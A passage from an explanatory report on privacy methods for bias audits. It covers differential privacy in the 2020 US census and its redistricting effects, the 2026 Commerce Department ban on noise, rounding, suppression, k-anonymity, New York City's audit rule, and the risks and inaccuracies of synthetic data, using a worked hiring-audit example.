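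The Bureau chose the higher April budget by setting an accuracy target and looking for the smallest budget that met it. In areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. The Bureau then invited comments for a month and received 48 detailed ones. Demographers wanted better figures for counties and tracts, which the target had neglected, and the Bureau more than doubled the budget measured in ρ, the unit it used for its own accounting. With the final settings, even towns and other places with only 200 to 249 residents met the target.

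Taken alone, an ε of 19.61 is a very weak privacy guarantee, because changing one person's record could make a result about 330 million times as likely. But this total covers all six geographic levels, and the Bureau also changed how it divided the budget among them. It cut the blocks' share of the budget for data on people from about half to 4%. That share largely determines how well an attacker can tell which block within a block group someone lives on. Calculated the same way, it corresponds to an ε of about 3.2, down from about 7.5 in April, so people's exact locations were better protected even though the total ε rose.

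The Bureau tested its settings on the 2010 data because adjusting them to suit the 2020 data would have leaked information about the people in it. A hiring company could similarly try several values of ε on the previous year's applicants and see how often each one changes the result of the four-fifths test. The company would need a different target from the Bureau's, because the rate for A, the largest group in the hiring audit, is accurate at almost any ε, and an error of five points would be nearly as large as the six-point gap between A and B.

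### The effect on voting districts

American states must draw congressional districts with nearly equal populations. A 1983 Supreme Court decision, *Karcher v. Daggett*, requires them to justify even differences smaller than the expected error in the census. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested whether states could still draw nearly equal districts if they treated the noisy figures as exact. They used software to draw thousands of realistic plans from the April 2021 demonstration data, then measured the districts with the published 2010 figures. For Pennsylvania, they drew 10,000 plans at ε = 12.2 in which no district's population differed from the average by more than 0.1%. When measured with the 2010 figures, 9,915 of those plans exceeded that limit.

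The error was small in each precinct, the voting area from which mapmakers build districts. At ε = 12.2, the average precinct's population changed by 18 people, or about 1%. But racially mixed precincts tended to lose people, and these errors add up when mixed precincts are adjacent. Two congressional districts in and around Philadelphia changed by an average of 2,151 people, compared with 308 for all the districts studied. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the Bureau's accuracy target was partly responsible because it favoured the largest racial group in each area. The Bureau's experiments suggest the ban on negative counts was the main cause.

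The researchers also looked at East Ramapo, a New York school district where a court had found that school board elections violated the Voting Rights Act. They estimated each voter's race from surname and address, using BISG, and drew 10,000 plans for the board's nine seats. In the 2010 data, 6,774 of these plans had two districts in which most voters were Black or Hispanic. With the noisy data, 58% of those 6,774 plans appeared to have fewer than two such districts, and none appeared to have more.

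Yet the noise hardly affected BISG's accuracy when the researchers checked it against North Carolina's voter registrations. Using surnames and addresses, the method misclassified 15.1% of 5.8 million voters with either set of census figures. An auditor who relies on BISG therefore can't assume that a good result for a whole state also holds for applicants in one town.

Cohen, Duchin and colleagues came to a more reassuring conclusion in *Census TopDown* (2022). They built a simpler version of the algorithm, called ToyDown, and studied both mainly on reconstructed 2010 data from Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with a tolerable population balance, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, in which racial groups prefer different candidates. Plaintiffs usually have to show this pattern in Voting Rights Act cases.

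The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A tolerable balance is a looser standard than 0.1%. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues also focused on one county, while Kenny and colleagues found their worst results in particular places across several states. Both teams used versions of the system that the Bureau later improved. When Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis with the final settings, the largest error in a congressional district's population fell from 2,164 people to 319. Most of their simulated plans for Louisiana's state senate stayed within a 5% limit, although plans with strict limits still often failed. The bias against mixed precincts remained, at about half its earlier size.

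Abowd and colleagues report that the final settings left the Voting Rights Act analysis unchanged for the vast majority of the plans they checked. The exceptions they describe are districts where a minority group makes up almost exactly half the population, so a difference of a handful of people can move its share above or below half.

### Swapping and ordinary census errors

Most of these comparisons treat the published 2010 figures as correct. Swapping had not changed the total population counts, but it had changed the reported racial make-up of blocks. Users could not tell by how much, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

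*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate the errors of both methods without seeing the confidential records. By then the Bureau had released the noisy 2010 counts from before post-processing. The noise in those counts averages zero, so the average difference between them and the final figures, over thousands of areas, estimates the bias in the final figures.

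For racial groups, they found little evidence that either swapping or the TopDown Algorithm was more accurate, although their estimates were imprecise. In the largest cities, swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the TopDown Algorithm had a smaller bias. *The Impact of De-Identification on Single-Year-of-Age Counts in the U.S. Census* (2023) also concludes that the two methods affect accuracy similarly, in this case for the counts of children that schools use for planning.

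Researchers also compared two independent runs of the TopDown Algorithm. If the errors were purely random, an area's errors in the two runs would be uncorrelated. In towns and cities, however, the correlation was as high as 0.63, so up to about 40% of the variation was systematic, and repeating the process would not have removed it.

A census also contains errors that have nothing to do with privacy. It misses some people, counts others twice and places some at the wrong address. Abowd and colleagues compare the error from the TopDown Algorithm with two simulations of these ordinary errors in the 2010 census:

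| Average error in total population | Block | County |
|---|---|---|
| TopDown Algorithm | 4.8 people | 1.75 people |
| Variation if the Bureau repeated the census | 1.5 people | 117 people |
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.4 people | 964 people |

Census counts affect federal funding mainly through the annual population estimates the Bureau bases on them. For a typical county, the ordinary errors in those counts are hundreds of times larger than the error from privacy protection. For a single block, the two are about equal, and Kenny and colleagues calculate that the TopDown Algorithm increased the variance of block populations by about 75%. Existing errors don't justify adding another of the same size, so people who rely on block figures had a real complaint, much stronger than that of people who rely on county totals.

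An auditor should make the same comparison before accepting guesses about race but rejecting noise as too inaccurate. In the earlier BISG example, mistaken guesses raised group B's measured selection rate by 1.1 percentage points, while noise at ε = 1 typically changes it by only about 0.12 points.

### The fight over the unprocessed figures

The Bureau at first published only the post-processed figures. In August 2021, 62 researchers asked it to also release its "noisy measurement files", which contain the noisy counts from before post-processing. Analysts could use these files to measure the bias and calculate proper margins of error. Justin Phillips, represented by a law clinic at Harvard, requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the Bureau refused.

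Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy as chief scientist, defends the refusal. He writes that the internal files mixed the noisy counts with confidential data and that staff had to write new software to separate them. The Bureau released the noisy counts for the redistricting data in June 2023 and a much larger set that October. A court later denied Phillips his legal fees because it found that the Bureau already intended to publish the counts well before he asked for them.

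The files were hard to use. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan, Simko and Imai, 2023) describes about eight pages of documentation that did not explain the variable codes, which the researchers had to copy from the Bureau's program files. The same statistic can also appear in several noisy versions, which an analyst has to combine, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Even then, Kenny and colleagues found an average error of 39 people in a block's population, while the median inhabited block has only 23 residents. Post-processing reduced the average error to 4.9 people. The unprocessed counts are therefore a poor guide to any one block, but they are better for checking whether the published figures are biased over many blocks.

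Abowd thinks the dispute should have been about the design of the published tables. These contain about 1.5 billion independent statistics, but the Bureau made 16 billion noisy measurements because it needed far more detail to create a full record for every person. This used up privacy budget on figures it never published. For a later and more detailed set of tables on racial and ethnic groups, the Bureau dropped the requirement for individual records. Nearly all of the 500 million statistics in those tables are the noisy counts themselves, and they come with margins of error.

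The hiring audit needs only six counts, so it can follow the later design. The company would give the auditor each noisy count unchanged, even if it is negative, and the standard deviation of the noise. If a negative number of applicants would confuse readers, the auditor can round it up to zero in the published table but should calculate the parity metrics from the unrounded noisy counts.

### Who decides how much accuracy to give up

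Before the 2020 data was released, Alabama's Republican officials sued to block the new system. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) describes one concern, that the noise could change the number of majority-Black districts in a redistricting plan. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* reports that the state eventually dropped the case and that mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

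In September 2025, America First Legal, a law group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed another suit in Florida. The group argued that Florida had been deprived of two House seats by differential privacy and by imputation, in which the Bureau statistically fills in people it could not reach. The Center Square reports that a three-judge panel dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and that they refiled it without the claim about differential privacy. That claim was weak anyway, because the Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets.

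The group and its allies had also argued that the noise favoured cities over rural areas. The National Conference of State Legislatures found in an analysis that it tended to favour rural areas over cities, as one would expect if post-processing adds people to sparsely populated blocks and removes them from crowded ones.

The rest of the case has reached the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice argues in its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* that the plaintiffs have no standing to challenge imputation and sued too late. A group of voters has also asked the court to reject the challenge, according to *ICYMI* (Pedroso, 2026), a statement from the foundation that supports them.

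Neither suit produced a ruling on how much accuracy the Bureau may give up for privacy. A committee of its senior executives set the amount in June 2021, in meetings totaling four and a half hours. Ruggles, a critic of the new system from the start, told The Center Square that the committee had allowed so little noise that the data were "virtually unaffected".

The Bureau tried to choose its method for 2030 more systematically. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how staff compared ten methods against seven published principles and again preferred noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee for block populations. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, overrode that decision with its June 2026 ban on noise.

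A hiring company, unlike the Bureau, may gain from choosing a smaller ε, because more noise makes a disparity harder to prove. If the company sets ε alone, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the value to protect its applicants or itself. The company and the auditor could agree on the value before either sees the results, and publish it with their reasons and the tests on the previous year's data. The applicants should also have a say, since they are the ones harmed if their data is exposed or the audit misses a disparity.

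## Coarsening and suppression, and the 2026 US ban on noise

An agency can publish less instead of adding noise. Coarsening means giving less detail, for example by rounding a count or combining two groups. Suppression means leaving a figure out. Both are older than differential privacy and easier to explain. Since June 2026 they have been almost the only methods the US Commerce Department lets the Census Bureau use in its publications. Their drawback for an auditor is that they remove a lot of information about the smallest groups and hardly any about the largest.

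### Rounding and withholding counts

The hiring company could round every count to the nearest ten, as Statistics Netherlands did in the DUO audit. Group C would then have 10 selections, close to the true 9, among 50 applicants. But readers would know only that the model selected between 5 and 14 people out of 45 to 54, so the ratio of C's selection rate to group A's could be from 0.31 to 1.04.

Rounding to tens typically changes a count by about 2.9, roughly as much as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Rounding to fives changes it by about 1.4, roughly as much as noise at ε = 1. Unlike noise, rounding errors do not average out when all the counts are small. If nine job families each had one group C selection and a tenth had none, all ten counts would round to zero, and the tables would show no group C selections instead of nine.

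Random rounding, also called probabilistic rounding, avoids the bias. Rounding to multiples of five, the company would publish C's 9 as 10 with 80% probability and as 5 with 20% probability, which gives 9 on average.

Agencies that suppress figures usually set a minimum cell size. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives the example of withholding any count below five. With a minimum of ten, the hiring company would withhold C's 9 selections. But readers could still calculate that count if the company published the total and the figures for the other groups, because 2,937 − 2,700 − 228 = 9. The company therefore has to withhold a second count, and the obvious choice is the next smallest, B's 228. In a table of groups by job family with totals for every row and column, hiding one count means withholding at least four in total.

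With both counts gone, readers can still work out that B and C had 237 selections between them. Group C had only 50 applicants, so B had at least 187 selections and a ratio between 0.66 and 0.83, which leaves the four-fifths test undecided. Readers who know that the minimum is ten can also tell that C is the group with fewer than ten selections, so C's ratio is at most 0.60 and B's is at least 0.80. An auditor who has to accept suppression should insist on publishing the minimum, because here that preserves the main finding without revealing C's exact count.

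### Combining groups

The company could also merge groups B and C, which together have 237 selections among 1,000 applicants, a rate of 23.7% and a ratio of 0.79. That ratio mostly reflects B and hides C's ratio of 0.60. It is also just below the four-fifths threshold, which B alone meets exactly. If the company merged C with A instead, B's ratio would be 0.802 and the company would pass. Both mergers protect group C's members, so a company that wants to pass can choose the second and justify it as a privacy measure.

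| Protection | What readers can tell about B's ratio | What readers can tell about C's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Noise at ε = 1 | Close to 0.80 (typical error 0.004) | Roughly 0.60 (typical error 0.08) |
| Counts rounded to tens | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.31 to 1.04 |
| B's and C's selections withheld, minimum secret | 0.66 to 0.83 | Almost nothing |
| B's and C's selections withheld, minimum of ten published | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.60 |
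| B and C merged | 0.79 for the two together | 0.79 for the two together |
| A and C merged | 0.80 | Nothing |

### k-anonymity

Coarsening can also protect individual records. A file is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least *k* − 1 others. Latanya Sweeney, who helped develop the idea around 2000, had identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching birth dates, sexes and postcodes to a voter list. To make the hiring file 5-anonymous, the company could replace ages with bands and postcodes with districts until every applicant matched at least four others.

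This hides which record belongs to whom, but not necessarily what happened to them. Suppose the company sorts the 50 members of group C into ten sets of five at random. The probability that the model rejected everyone in any one set is (41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or 35%, so on average three or four of the ten sets would reveal the result of every member. A stricter rule could require both outcomes in each set, but with only nine successful applicants, the company could then form at most nine sets. It would also have to blur ages and postcodes further to make the records in each set match.

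Airbnb used k-anonymity with an extra condition of this kind in Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 to measure racial differences in guests' booking success rates. An outside contractor judges each guest's perceived race from their name and photo. Airbnb coarsens the booking records so that each one matches several others and every matching set contains more than one race, which keeps its own analysts from telling which label belongs to which guest. Airbnb later reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as White. A platform with millions of bookings can coarsen its records this much and still detect a gap of under three points, but the hiring company can't do that for group C.

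### New York City's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules allow the auditor to exclude from the ratio calculations any category with less than 2% of the data. Group C makes up 0.5% of the hiring data, so the auditor could leave out its ratio of 0.60.

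The summary must still give the excluded category's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reasons for leaving it out. Anyone can therefore calculate the missing ratio by dividing C's 18% by A's 30%. They can also work out that 18% of 50 applicants is nine people, so the rule gives C's members no privacy. It makes more sense as a precaution against unreliable ratios, but a percentage is a poor threshold for that. An employer with a million applicants could leave out a group of 19,000, although the standard error of that group's selection rate would be only about 0.3 percentage points.

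Reviews of the law have found bigger problems than the 2% rule. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers could not tell whether the others were breaking it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

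### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

The US government went much further in favour of coarsening on 4 June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued order DAO 216-26. It covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release to the public. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries, suppression as redacting values, and coarsening as reducing detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. The agencies must prefer coarsening and may never use noise. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

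Before releasing each product, the agency's director must also work with the department's lawyers to evaluate the laws that apply to it. The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the agencies have to protect people equally well with fewer methods.

The order names no individual techniques, so the Bureau had to decide which ones it covers. Bureau officials explained their reading at a statistics conference in Boston in August. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the ban includes swapping, random changes to data and "formally private" methods such as differential privacy. The ban also covers synthetic data as a final product, though staff may still use artificial records to test code. The Bureau may still use random subsampling, which keeps only a random part of the records, and probabilistic rounding.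 Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, adds that the Bureau can't use such rounding for the 2030 census and needs approval for each other product that uses it.

Officials say the permitted random methods differ from noise because those methods leave the underlying records intact. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. The hiring company could add Laplace noise to C's published count or round it at random, and the applicants' records would stay intact either way. Both methods replace the 9 with a nearby number chosen by chance, but the Bureau's reading permits only the rounding.

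Research is largely exempt. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, outside researchers working in its secure data centres may use other methods, and so may its own staff in papers and talks, if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Products already published stay as they are. Statistics on employers and jobs that draw on state unemployment insurance records will also keep their noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements with the Bureau.

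### Accuracy and the case for the ban

The Bureau gives accuracy as the main reason for the order and says that noise had raised concerns about how far people could trust the figures. At the conference, officials added that noise is hard to explain, while users can see where an agency has rounded or withheld something. This argument has some merit. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no position on the ban, points out that a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, and that a suppressed figure is absent rather than altered. The range "5 to 14 selections" is a correct statement about group C, whereas a reader who sees "10 selections" after noise may not realise that the figure is wrong.

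That benefit depends on readers treating a rounded figure as a range. Anyone who calculates a selection rate from rounded counts gets a wrong answer, just as with noise, and for group C the error can be larger. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. In the hiring table, noise at ε = 1 is more accurate than rounding to tens, but not more accurate than rounding to fives. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how much protection an agency wants.

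Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped reconstruction. If so, the ban forces the Bureau to choose between much less detail and much weaker protection. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with earlier ones or "incredibly unsafe". The prediction is too sweeping, because most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will barely change, but it is more plausible for the census. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the last redistricting data without noise date from 1980 and had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block figures only for some areas.

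People at the conference also objected to how the department had made the decision. Several speakers accepted that the department could put accuracy first, but thought statisticians should choose the method. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said that balancing accuracy against confidentiality was "inherently a policy decision". Hart agrees and notes that the Bureau had long presented its choice of ε as a technical matter, when it was deciding how much risk to accept. That criticism of the earlier policy is fair, but it is a better argument for debating ε openly than for banning every method that uses it. The department issued the order without a public comment period, and Jarosz and colleagues write that officials offered anecdotes in its favour but no solid research.

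Some critics suspect that the ban is partly meant to help identify noncitizens. Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* reaches this conclusion and quotes a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as arguing that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status from the census. The quotation shows that an influential supporter wanted to identify noncitizens, but not that the department did. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), officials denied any political objective and said that their interpretation of the confidentiality law had not changed.

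### The delayed survey

The ban soon delayed the American Community Survey, the main source of local figures on subjects such as income, education and language. On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for its one-year estimates open while it looked for a way to comply. It published them on 29 October, and the Census State Data Centers (2026) described them as the survey's first release under the new policy. The estimates cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set of tables covers areas with 20,000 or more.

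Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which combine five annual surveys. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the next set in January 2027. That set will contain four years of data protected by the old methods and one year protected by the new ones. The first set made entirely without noise will cover 2025 to 2029, so any loss of detail may appear gradually.

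An unnamed insider told Schneider (2026), in *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader*, that the delay had also led to friction between Donna Daily, who had run the survey's office, and the political appointees in charge. Schneider reports that Daily lost her post in November after more than 35 years at the Bureau.

Accounts differ on how much data the public will lose. Talking Points Memo, using attendees' notes from the conference, reports that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Hart, who also attended, reports that the Bureau will not discontinue any products. Both could be right if the Bureau keeps a product but publishes fewer tables in it. The Bureau says that its remaining methods can reduce the amount and detail of data on small areas and groups. APDU gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people and even county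 figures may be hard to publish. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which will give a clearer picture of the losses.

### The proposal to stop asking about race

A government that can't use noise to protect detailed figures on race has a new argument for not collecting them. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census used the order to justify removing questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main form. In September, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) formally proposed restricting such questions, on the grounds that a count for dividing seats in Congress should be "colorblind". It would also exclude many noncitizens from the count.

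The census has recorded race in some form since 1790. According to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), the Census Bureau believes a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. It could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and take the information from existing government records, but it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts that way. Civil rights advocates object that the government, rather than people themselves, would then determine their race.

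The Bureau extended the comment deadline to 2 November. Advocates counted more than 100,000 comments, and an analysis of about 52,000 published by mid-October found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole. People who comment on a census form are not a representative sample, so the 86% does not measure public opinion.

### What auditors would lose

The ban does not apply to private companies or their auditors, who can still add noise to a hiring table. But American auditors use census tables as reference data, and coarser tables would make their estimates worse. BISG, for instance, relies on them for where each group's members live. In the earlier example, an applicant's neighbourhood made group B the most likely, at 71%. Suppose the Bureau published only county figures, and her county was home to the same share of each group's members. Her address would then add no information, and the auditor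 would wrongly place her in group A based on her surname.

Without a race question in 2030, auditors would have to use the increasingly outdated 2020 tables or the survey, which samples only some households and has large errors in small neighbourhoods. If the Bureau took race from government records instead, any mistakes in those records would carry over into every estimate based on them.

Auditors also need population figures to judge whether the people in an audit are typical. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) told the Bureau that researchers use census data on race to draw representative samples, and that states and localities would have no comparable source of complete figures. In the hiring audit, Group C supplied 50 of the 10,000 applicants. If census tables showed that it made up 2% of the local workforce, the auditor would expect about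 200 and could ask whether the company's advertisements or application form had discouraged people from applying. Even a perfectly accurate table of selection rates wouldn't show this shortfall, because it covers only those who applied.

The order would also complicate an American version of the DUO audit. If the Census Bureau linked the company's applicants to their census answers and released totals for each group, it would probably have to coarsen or suppress them. A researcher doing the same analysis in one of the Bureau's secure data centres could still protect the figures with noise.

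## Synthetic data in place of real records

Protected totals let an auditor answer only the questions they thought of in advance. Exploring further requires individual records, which synthetic data are meant to provide without exposing anyone. The company fits a statistical model to its real records, generates artificial ones from the model and gives those to the auditor. Zaccour and colleagues note that Deloitte and Algorithm Audit, the NGO that audited DUO, have both presented synthetic data as a workable audit tool. But artificial records can still reveal facts about real people, and in several tests the disparities an auditor would be looking for shrank or disappeared.

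### How a generator works

In a fully synthetic file, every value comes from the model, while a partially synthetic file replaces only some columns or some people's records. For example, the hiring company could keep each applicant's real job type and decision, and replace only age, postcode and group. This keeps more of the real data, but those real values may help someone recognise an applicant.

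One common method fills the file a column at a time:

1. Count the applicants in each group, and draw a group for each artificial applicant in the same proportions.
2. Estimate from the real records how job type depends on group, and draw a job type for each artificial applicant accordingly.
3. Estimate how the decision depends on group and job type, and draw a decision. Continue until every column is full.

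Other generators select the relationships automatically. PrivBayes and MST link each column to a few closely related ones, count how often the linked values occur together, and draw records that fit those counts. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce artificial records and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

A generator can also have a differential privacy guarantee, but only if it adds noise at every step that uses the real records, including the choice of which columns to link. The company can then draw as many artificial records as it likes without using more of the privacy budget. PrivBayes and MST offer this guarantee, but the basic version of CTGAN does not.

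### Why artificial records can expose people

Synthetic data can reveal information about real people because the generator learned from their records, although sellers often argue that nobody can identify a person from a file that contains no real people. Suppose only one applicant from group C is over 60. If the synthetic file contains group C applicants over 60, the generator probably learned from her record that such people exist, so a reader could infer that she probably applied.

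*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) tested this risk on five generators. In each round, the attacker picked a target, and the data holder secretly included either the target's record or someone else's in the real data. The holder then fitted a generator to that data and gave the attacker the artificial records. When the generator had no formal privacy guarantee, the attacker could tell with high confidence whether certain unusual people were in the real data.

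The two generators with a privacy guarantee could protect these people, but they made the synthetic data significantly less accurate, and nobody could predict which patterns the data would preserve. Some existing software also did not provide the privacy it guaranteed, so Stadler and colleagues had to rewrite it. They conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation.

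Many companies check whether their synthetic data protects privacy by measuring how closely the artificial records resemble real ones. Stadler and colleagues found that such tests severely underestimate the risk. Ganev and De Cristofaro later showed that an attacker could reconstruct many of the unusual records in the real data by repeatedly requesting the similarity scores.

### The Census Bureau's synthetic files

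The US Census Bureau has published synthetic records for years. For its SIPP Synthetic Beta, it linked a long-running survey of income and benefits to tax and social security records. The linked file was too sensitive to release, so the Bureau modelled every variable and published four synthetic versions. Comparing the versions shows researchers how much a result depends on the random draws used to create the data. The Bureau also released a synthetic database of business establishments.

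*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) compared more than 500 statistics from the synthetic file with the same statistics from the real one, which covers about 783,000 people. The median difference was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as average earnings, and 24% for regression results. Median earnings were nearly identical in the two files, and the synthetic file reproduced the earnings gap between Black and White people.

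Regressions on the synthetic file led to the same statistical conclusion as the real data only 63% of the time. When the conclusions differed, a relationship that was significant in the real data had almost always lost its significance in the synthetic data, which is a worrying kind of error for an audit. Some relationships became stronger, though. The earnings premium for an advanced degree rose from 328% in the real data to 453% in the synthetic data. Stanley and Totty, who work at the Bureau, regard these results as a lower bound on how well synthetic data can perform, because methods have improved since the file was designed in the early 2000s.

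In 2021, the Census Bureau said it was working towards a fully synthetic version of the American Community Survey's public records. Ruggles, who also opposed adding noise to the 2020 census data, objected that synthetic data contain only the relationships their makers chose to model, so researchers could not use them to discover anything unexpected. In December 2022, the Bureau said the science did not yet exist to give the whole survey formal privacy protection, and kept its existing methods. Since June 2026, the Commerce Department's order has barred it from publishing new synthetic data as a final product.

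### Validation and verification servers

The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file before staff have repeated the analysis on the real records, a service known as validation. A researcher writes a program, tests it on the synthetic file and sends it to the Bureau. Staff run it on the confidential file, check the output for disclosure risk and return the approved results.

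Simple requests can take as little as seven working days, but faulty code or small samples cause delays. The Bureau also limits how much output each project may have. *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* recommends validation to settle remaining doubts about accuracy.

A verification server reveals less, because it reports only how close the synthetic result is to the real one. The hiring auditor might ask whether a ratio of 0.95 in the synthetic file is within 0.05 of the true ratio, and the server would return "no". The auditor could narrow down the true ratio by asking about 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so these answers need protection too.

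The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has worked with the IRS to speed up research on confidential tax records. It created synthetic tax data, starting with people who had not filed a return, and built a prototype server that runs researchers' programs on the real records. The server adds differentially private noise to the results, which reduces the need for staff to check each one by hand. An auditor could use a similar server to get an answer within hours, but would have to divide a privacy budget among the requests.

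### Israel's birth records

Synthetic records from a carefully planned release can be accurate enough to use without validation, at least for certain purposes. In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published 165,915 synthetic records of births in 2014. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with ministry staff and outside researchers. They had proposed publishing noisy tables, but the staff insisted on individual records.

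The file has only six columns: the month of birth, the mother's age, how many children she had had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. The ministry set eight tests in advance, and the file PrivBayes produced had to pass them all. To avoid wasting privacy budget on failed attempts, the team first tested its settings on public American birth records. The total ε was 9.98. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that this gives only a very weak guarantee in theory, but they cite evidence that it protects people against realistic attackers.

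In the most important test, no count in any table could be wrong by more than 1% of all births. The largest error was 0.44%, or about 730 births. That is small for a national table, but a group as rare as group C would have only about 830 members in a file of this size. In the hiring data, a 1% limit would be 100 people, so the generator could change C's nine selections to zero and still pass.

The ministry also refused to publish any unique record, even an artificial one, so the team altered the synthetic file until none remained. Such a rule would be a problem for an audit of group C, because many of its 50 members would be unique in a detailed file. The Israeli file omits the mother's population group because too many values were missing. Its documentation warns against uses the ministry had not planned for.

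### Simulated audits with synthetic data

Zaccour and colleagues tested synthetic data in the same simulated audits of parole and health insurance that they had used for noisy tables. They fitted four generators (PrivBayes, CTGAN, CopulaGAN and a Gaussian copula) to 7,500 real parole records and, separately, to 20,000 real insurance records. They drew 100 synthetic samples from each fitted generator, each the same size as the real sample, and checked how often the parity metric fell within the 95% confidence interval from the audit on real data.

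The table gives the results for three of the generators when the auditor had access to the model's outputs:

| Audit | Real disparity | CopulaGAN | CTGAN | PrivBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Low | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Parole | High | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Insurance | Low | 7% | 6% | under 1% |
| Insurance | High | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The PrivBayes samples always suggested parity, whether the real disparity was low or high. The other three generators reflected some of the difference between the low and high cases but understated every disparity. Auditors using these samples could miss a disparity or even name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

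Small sample sizes do not explain these errors. When the auditor received a random 30% of the real records instead, 64% to 72% of the estimates fell within the interval. For insurance, that 30% sample contained about 20,000 records, the same number as each synthetic sample.

Zaccour and colleagues created the high-disparity cases by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. This would have disrupted the usual relationships between race and other characteristics, and may have made the data unusually hard to imitate. But the generators also did badly on the unaltered data, where the disparities were low.

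### Why differences between groups vanish

A generator can get every column right and still lose a disparity. Suppose the hiring company fills office and warehouse jobs, selecting 32% of the 6,000 office applicants and 25.4% of the 4,000 warehouse applicants. About 62% of group A apply for office jobs, compared with 40% of groups B and C.

There are three relationships to model: between group and job type, between job type and decision, and between group and decision. MST keeps only enough links to connect all the columns, so here it keeps the two strongest. It judges strength by how much one column reveals about another across the whole file. Since 90% of applicants belong to group A, knowing an applicant's group says little about the decision, and MST drops that link. Even without any privacy noise, the synthetic file then gives these rates on average:

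| Group | Real rate | Real ratio to A | Synthetic rate | Synthetic ratio to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.00 | 29.5% | 1.00 |
| B | 24% | 0.80 | 28.1% | 0.95 |
| C | 18% | 0.60 | 28.1% | 0.95 |

Only the part of the disparity that comes from job type remains. The overall selection rate, the group sizes, and the number of applicants for each type of job are all correct, so an ordinary quality check might find nothing wrong.

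Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, examined why generators reproduce some groups less accurately than others. A model may be too simple to capture one group's patterns even if it suits the majority. Sampling error and privacy noise also affect small groups more, and all three sources of error can add up.

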